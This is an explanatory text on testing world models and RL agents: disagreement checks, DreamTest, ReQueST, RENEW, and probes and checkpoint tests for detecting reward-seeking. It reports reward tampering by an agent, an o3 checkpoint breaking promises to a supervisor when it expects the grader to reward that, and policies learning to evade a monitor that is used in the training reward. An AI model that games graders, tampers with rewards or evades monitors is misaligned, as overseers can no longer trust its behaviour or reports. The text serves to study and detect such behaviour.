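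vₖ(s) = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏv(sₖ)

If the model and the value function are both accurate, the estimates agree for every k. Disagreement therefore means that the model, the value function or both are wrong, though it doesn't show which.

Suppose the delivery robot is on tile 3, and its value function has learned from real trips down the corridor. The direct estimate of the tile's value is 0.48. If the robot imagines one step through the fire door, it reaches the tray with its parcel, and the estimate becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A difference this large is a good reason to check the door.

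Filos and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of levels from five video games. Disagreement was low on the training levels and higher on levels the agents had never seen, but it fell on the unseen levels as the number of training levels grew. Disagreement can therefore indicate unfamiliar situations without training an ensemble.

This check is less useful when the value function has learned from the same imagined rollouts it is supposed to check. Filos and colleagues note that Dreamer's value function learned only from the model's rollouts, so training in effect made the two agree. A value function trained this way would also rate tile 3 at 0.9, and the warning about the door would disappear. Training on real data helps prevent estimates that are consistent but wrong. Ensembles can fail in a similar way, as they did when Dreamer's imagined rollouts drifted back to familiar states.

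### Searching for rare failures

Random trials are a poor way to find a failure that happens once in 1,000 trips, since even 290 trials have only a 25% chance of including one. DreamTest, which Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *DREAMTEST*, uses a world model to choose which trials to run. It works like this:

1. The world model learns from the log of an agent's training, including every observation and action.
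2. Given a possible test, such as a car park layout and a starting position, it imagines what the agent would do and what would happen.
3. At each imagined step, it predicts the probability that the episode ends there and the probability that such an ending would be a failure. Multiplying the two and adding up the results gives a failure score.
4. A search proposes 50 tests with high scores, and an ordinary simulator runs them.

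For example, an imagined parking attempt might have a 30% chance of ending at step 40, and an ending there might have a 90% chance of being a crash. If the attempt otherwise ends at step 60, with a 10% chance of failure, the score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. DreamTest averages the scores of several rollouts for each test.

In 50 simulator runs, the best versions of DreamTest found an average of 14.5 new failures in a parking agent, 21.5 in a simulated humanoid and 12.2 in a simulated car that steers by camera. The best competing methods found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, though the difference for the humanoid could be due to chance. Random tests of the parking agent found 0.5.

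Imagining the episode mattered most for the car. Without that step, a measure of how well the system ranks failures above successes fell from 0.39 to 0.18. The measure hardly changed for the humanoid, probably because its starting pose largely determines whether it falls.

An inaccurate world model does less harm when it is used to choose tests than when it is used for training. If it wrongly predicts a crash, running the test in the simulator reveals the mistake, and only one run is wasted. But if it wrongly predicts success, the search is unlikely to select that test and will then miss the failure.

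Developers shouldn't rely on the world model that trained a policy to find that policy's failures, because if the policy exploits an error in the model, the search will count the exploit as a success. DreamTest avoids this by training a separate model on what the agent did in the simulator, but it predicts the agent's actions with a learned copy instead of running the agent itself. The copy accounted for about 80% of the variation in the actions of the parking agent and the humanoid, and 64% for the car, so the search could miss an unusual habit that the copy doesn't share. The 50 tests also can't show how often the agent fails in ordinary use, because they are chosen for seeming likely to fail.

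### Asking people about imagined behaviour

A trial on a real robot reveals a dangerous mistake only when the robot makes it. People could instead judge the behaviour in simulation, before the robot acts. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for this called ReQueST.

ReQueST first trains a world model on recorded behaviour and uses it to generate imagined rollouts. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and an ensemble of reward models learns from the labels. This repeats until the person is satisfied with the predictions, and only then does an agent act on them in the real environment. To make good use of the person's time, ReQueST searches for four kinds of rollout:

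- those on which the reward models disagree most, where a label is likely to change their predictions;
- those with the highest predicted reward, which can expose reward hacking;
- those with the lowest predicted reward, which provide examples of danger;
- those that differ most from the rollouts already labelled.

Searching for high predicted rewards could have caught the delivery robot's mistake about the shelf. A reviewer would have seen an imagined robot parked beside the shelf and labelled the scene neutral. The reward model could then have learned to predict a reward below 0.6 for that scene before a real robot went there.

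Reddy and colleagues found a similar error in a navigation task with a goal and a trap. The reward model had learned from its first few examples that moving up and to the right was good, even past the goal. The rollouts with the highest predicted reward therefore went to the far corner, and the reviewer labelled them neutral. The final reward model correctly classified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap, even though it started much closer to the trap than in training. Agents whose reward models learned only from real behaviour in the training environment failed 75% of the time.

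This test of ReQueST took place under favourable conditions. A program with access to the true rewards served as the reviewer, and the researchers supplied the rules of movement, so errors in a learned world model could not affect the results. When the agent started from the same place as in training, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods.

ReQueST also has to balance how informative a rollout is against how realistic it is. It searches for the rollout τ that maximises

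J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J scores the rollout by one of the four criteria and p is its probability according to the world model. A small λ allows strange but revealing rollouts. This was essential in the navigation task, where the agent had to learn about a trap it rarely came near. In a racing game with a learned world model, ReQueST did best when it showed only rollouts that the model considered possible. Reddy and colleagues add that people may struggle to judge unrealistic images.

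### Real reviewers in a 3D world

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with people, using an agent that collected apples in a 3D world. Contractors explored this world for 160 hours to provide data for the world model, then spent 10 hours rating imagined clips. For each clip, they drew a curve showing how good the situation was at each moment.

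In a version of the world with cliff edges, the ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An ordinary model-free agent ate all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, and contractors caused all the ones before the agent was ready for testing, by making mistakes while exploring.

Another version tested reward tampering. The distance between two blocks determined the reward signal, so an agent could change its reward by bumping into them. The model-free agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high for the rest of the episode, and collected hardly any apples. The ReQueST agent instead used a reward model trained on people's ratings, which were low for clips of the agent close to a block. The ReQueST agent touched the blocks far less often and was the only agent that could do the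 task.

This is encouraging evidence that people can discourage tampering before an agent tries it. But the reviewers were told to treat the blocks as dangerous. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may find ways to tamper that people can't recognise.

### When the imagined rollout is wrong

Reviewers can judge only what a rollout shows. If a video model shows a grasp succeeding when it would actually have missed, reviewers will label the rollout good, just as the success classifier did.

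Rahtz and colleagues ran into this kind of error. If the red blocks weren't visible in the first frame, their world model generated blocks in arbitrary places, so they chose starting positions from which the agent was likely to see the real ones. They write that people could in principle decide whether an agent is safe by watching its imagined rollouts, but their own rollouts didn't stay coherent for a whole episode or match the real environment closely enough for this. Exploring the world model by hand did help, for example by walking backwards off a cliff to see what the model would show.

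*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes asking reviewers which of two imagined clips is more realistic, not which is better. Suppose one clip shows a robot passing through a wall and delivering its parcel early. Reviewers who judge success may prefer that clip and reinforce the error, whereas reviewers who judge realism would reject it.

The answers train the world model directly. Let ℓ(A) be the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each step in clip A. The predicted chance that a reviewer finds clip A more realistic than clip B is

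P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

For clips of a single step, the predicted chance that reviewers prefer clip A to clip B is the model's probability of A divided by the sum of its probabilities of A and B. If the model assigns a 90% probability to passing through a wall and 10% to stopping in front of it, the formula predicts that reviewers will prefer the stop 10% of the time. When reviewers do prefer the stop, training raises its probability relative to passing through.

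Each answer carries little information. With randomly chosen questions, learning simple worlds as well as from 1,000 recorded steps took about a million answers. RENEW therefore starts with a trained world model and selects questions mostly about states where an ensemble's predictions differ. With 1,600 answers, it raised the share of correctly predicted steps in 10-by-10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the states were chosen at random. In 20-by-20 mazes, the two methods reached 94.9% and 93.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

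A program that knew the true rules gave all the answers, so it isn't clear how well RENEW would work with people, who make mistakes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the accuracy and uncertainty of the repaired models but didn't test whether policies trained in them did better in reality.

Some errors would remain even if reviewers judged realism perfectly. A reviewer would notice a simulated robot rolling through a wall, but a robot rolling through an open fire door looks realistic even if the real door has since been shut. An ensemble trained while the door was open would not flag the error either.

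A developer could combine the two methods by asking whether the rollouts with the highest predicted reward are realistic. A search for high reward is likely to find errors in the world model as well as in the reward model.

### Testing what the agent pursues

An agent can pass all these checks while pursuing the wrong goal, if that goal leads to the same behaviour as the right one. To tell two goals apart, a tester needs a situation where they lead to different actions. For the delivery robot, moving the tray is enough. Finding such a situation is harder for a language model that may be seeking reward, because a reward-seeking model behaves as its developers want whenever the grader rewards that behaviour.

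Højmark and colleagues create such a situation by changing what the model has learned about its grader:

1. They generate about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and memos, which describe a grader that prefers one style of code, for example single quotes. A similar number describe developers who prefer double quotes.
2. They train one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped.
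3. They give both copies the same programming tasks, without the documents, and count how often each uses single quotes.

If R is the share of answers with single quotes, the result is

gap = R(grader wants single, developers want double) − R(grader wants double, developers want single)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader, and a negative one means it sides with the developers. For their main comparisons, Højmark and colleagues use the difference in log-odds instead, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further.

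The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, never how AI models respond, so the model can't simply copy the behaviour. They give the grader and the developers opposing preferences because a model that learned only the grader's might infer that everyone shares them, and follow them to be helpful. Højmark and colleagues don't state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise the test and act accordingly.

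To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right target, but the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers also tested two models that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in one case, and from 2 to 15 in the other.

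They then applied the method to *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training, from a run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. This time the documents were about honesty. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done |
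|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. In the tests of coding style, gaps that involved the grader also tended to grow during training, while gaps between users and leadership changed comparatively little. It is therefore unlikely that the model had just become more ready to follow whatever it had read.

One copy of the late checkpoint learned from documents that the grader rewarded completing the task. It broke its promise about as often as the checkpoint had before seeing any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. The other copy learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and it mostly kept its promise. This suggests that the checkpoint's honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

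The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. A result showing no gap is hard to interpret, because the model may have failed to recall the documents. The style tests required 36 fine-tuned models for each checkpoint, so repeating them often would take a lot of compute. More capable models might detect that someone had planted the information.

The delivery robot can't learn from documents, but engineers can offer it choices, as Brown and Young did with objects in mazes. The engineers first have to guess which other goals the robot is likely to have. For example, if tile 10 is also the brightest tile, moving only the tray won't distinguish "go to tile 10" from "go to the light".

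### Reading a plan before the agent acts

Researchers can sometimes tell what an agent is about to do from the activity inside its network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The agent has no separate world model.

The researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict one fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the puzzle, the probes predicted whether the agent would later step there or push a box from there, and in which direction. Together, these predictions mapped the agent's intended route.

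A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the internal activity to represent a different route. The agent then tended to follow the new route. This is much stronger evidence than the map alone because it shows that the plan affects behaviour.

With similar probes, engineers might see that the delivery robot plans to go to tile 10 while the tray stands on tile 6, and stop it before it moves. But they would still have to move the tray to tell the two goals apart, because both produce the same plan in the usual layout. Probes also have to be trained on many examples of known routes, and a policy that simply reacts to each situation may have no plan. Success in a small puzzle, where a plan is a path over squares, doesn't guarantee that researchers can read the plans of a language model.

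### Testing every checkpoint

To detect drift, developers can give every checkpoint the same tasks and safety questions, which they keep out of training. For instance, the models that wrote their own exercises scored gradually lower on regular safety tests.

Developers should look at individual results as well as averages. Xu and colleagues took 10,658 starting poses from the humanoid's training log and reran them with the final agent. The outcome changed in 845 cases, with 439 failures becoming successes and 406 successes becoming failures. The failure rate fell only from 7.0% to 6.6%, so the average would have hidden most of the change. Some outcomes probably changed by chance, because they reran each pose only once.

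Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If developers compare 20 checkpoints with the original model, and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 64% even if nothing has changed (assuming the errors are independent). Lowering the chance per comparison to 0.25% reduces the overall chance to about 5%. But detecting a fall from 80% to 70% then takes about 550 trials per version instead of 290. That many trials is usually practical for a language model answering questions, but not for a robot arm if someone has to reset the objects after every trial.

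Tests can also miss a change that nobody thought to test for, such as a preference for owls acquired through subliminal learning. A language model's written reasoning may suggest what else to test, but it can be incomplete. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on its beliefs about its grader without writing them down.

### When a monitor becomes a reward

Adding a working monitor to the training reward, as HaWMPO did with its hallucination score, can improve behaviour, but it makes the monitor's results harder to interpret. A policy can then score well either by avoiding the problem or by producing versions of it that the monitor misses.

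Suppose a policy produces 1,000 rollouts, of which 100 exploit an error in the world model. A detector flags 90 of those 100 and none of the others. Of the 910 unflagged rollouts, 900, or about 99%, don't exploit the error.

Training now penalises every flagged rollout until that behaviour disappears. The ten undetected exploits still earn more reward than the honest rollouts, so training reinforces them. If each round doubles their odds relative to honest rollouts, undetected exploits will make up more than half of all rollouts after seven rounds, and the detector will still flag nothing.

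KataGo usually learned to beat the adversaries it trained against but still lost to newly trained ones. Similarly, the Claude models that trained on situations resembling a safety test improved more on that test than elsewhere.

Højmark and colleagues think reward-seeking could make the problem worse. If developers train a reward-seeking model not to lie, it may learn only which situations lead graders to punish lying. It would then pass similar tests without becoming honest in other situations.

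Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some monitors out of training and using them only to decide when to stop or which checkpoint to release. Using monitors this way still creates some bias. If 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 80% and each gets 290 trials, the best one will have a measured success rate of about 84% by luck. Developers therefore need to run new trials on the checkpoint they choose.
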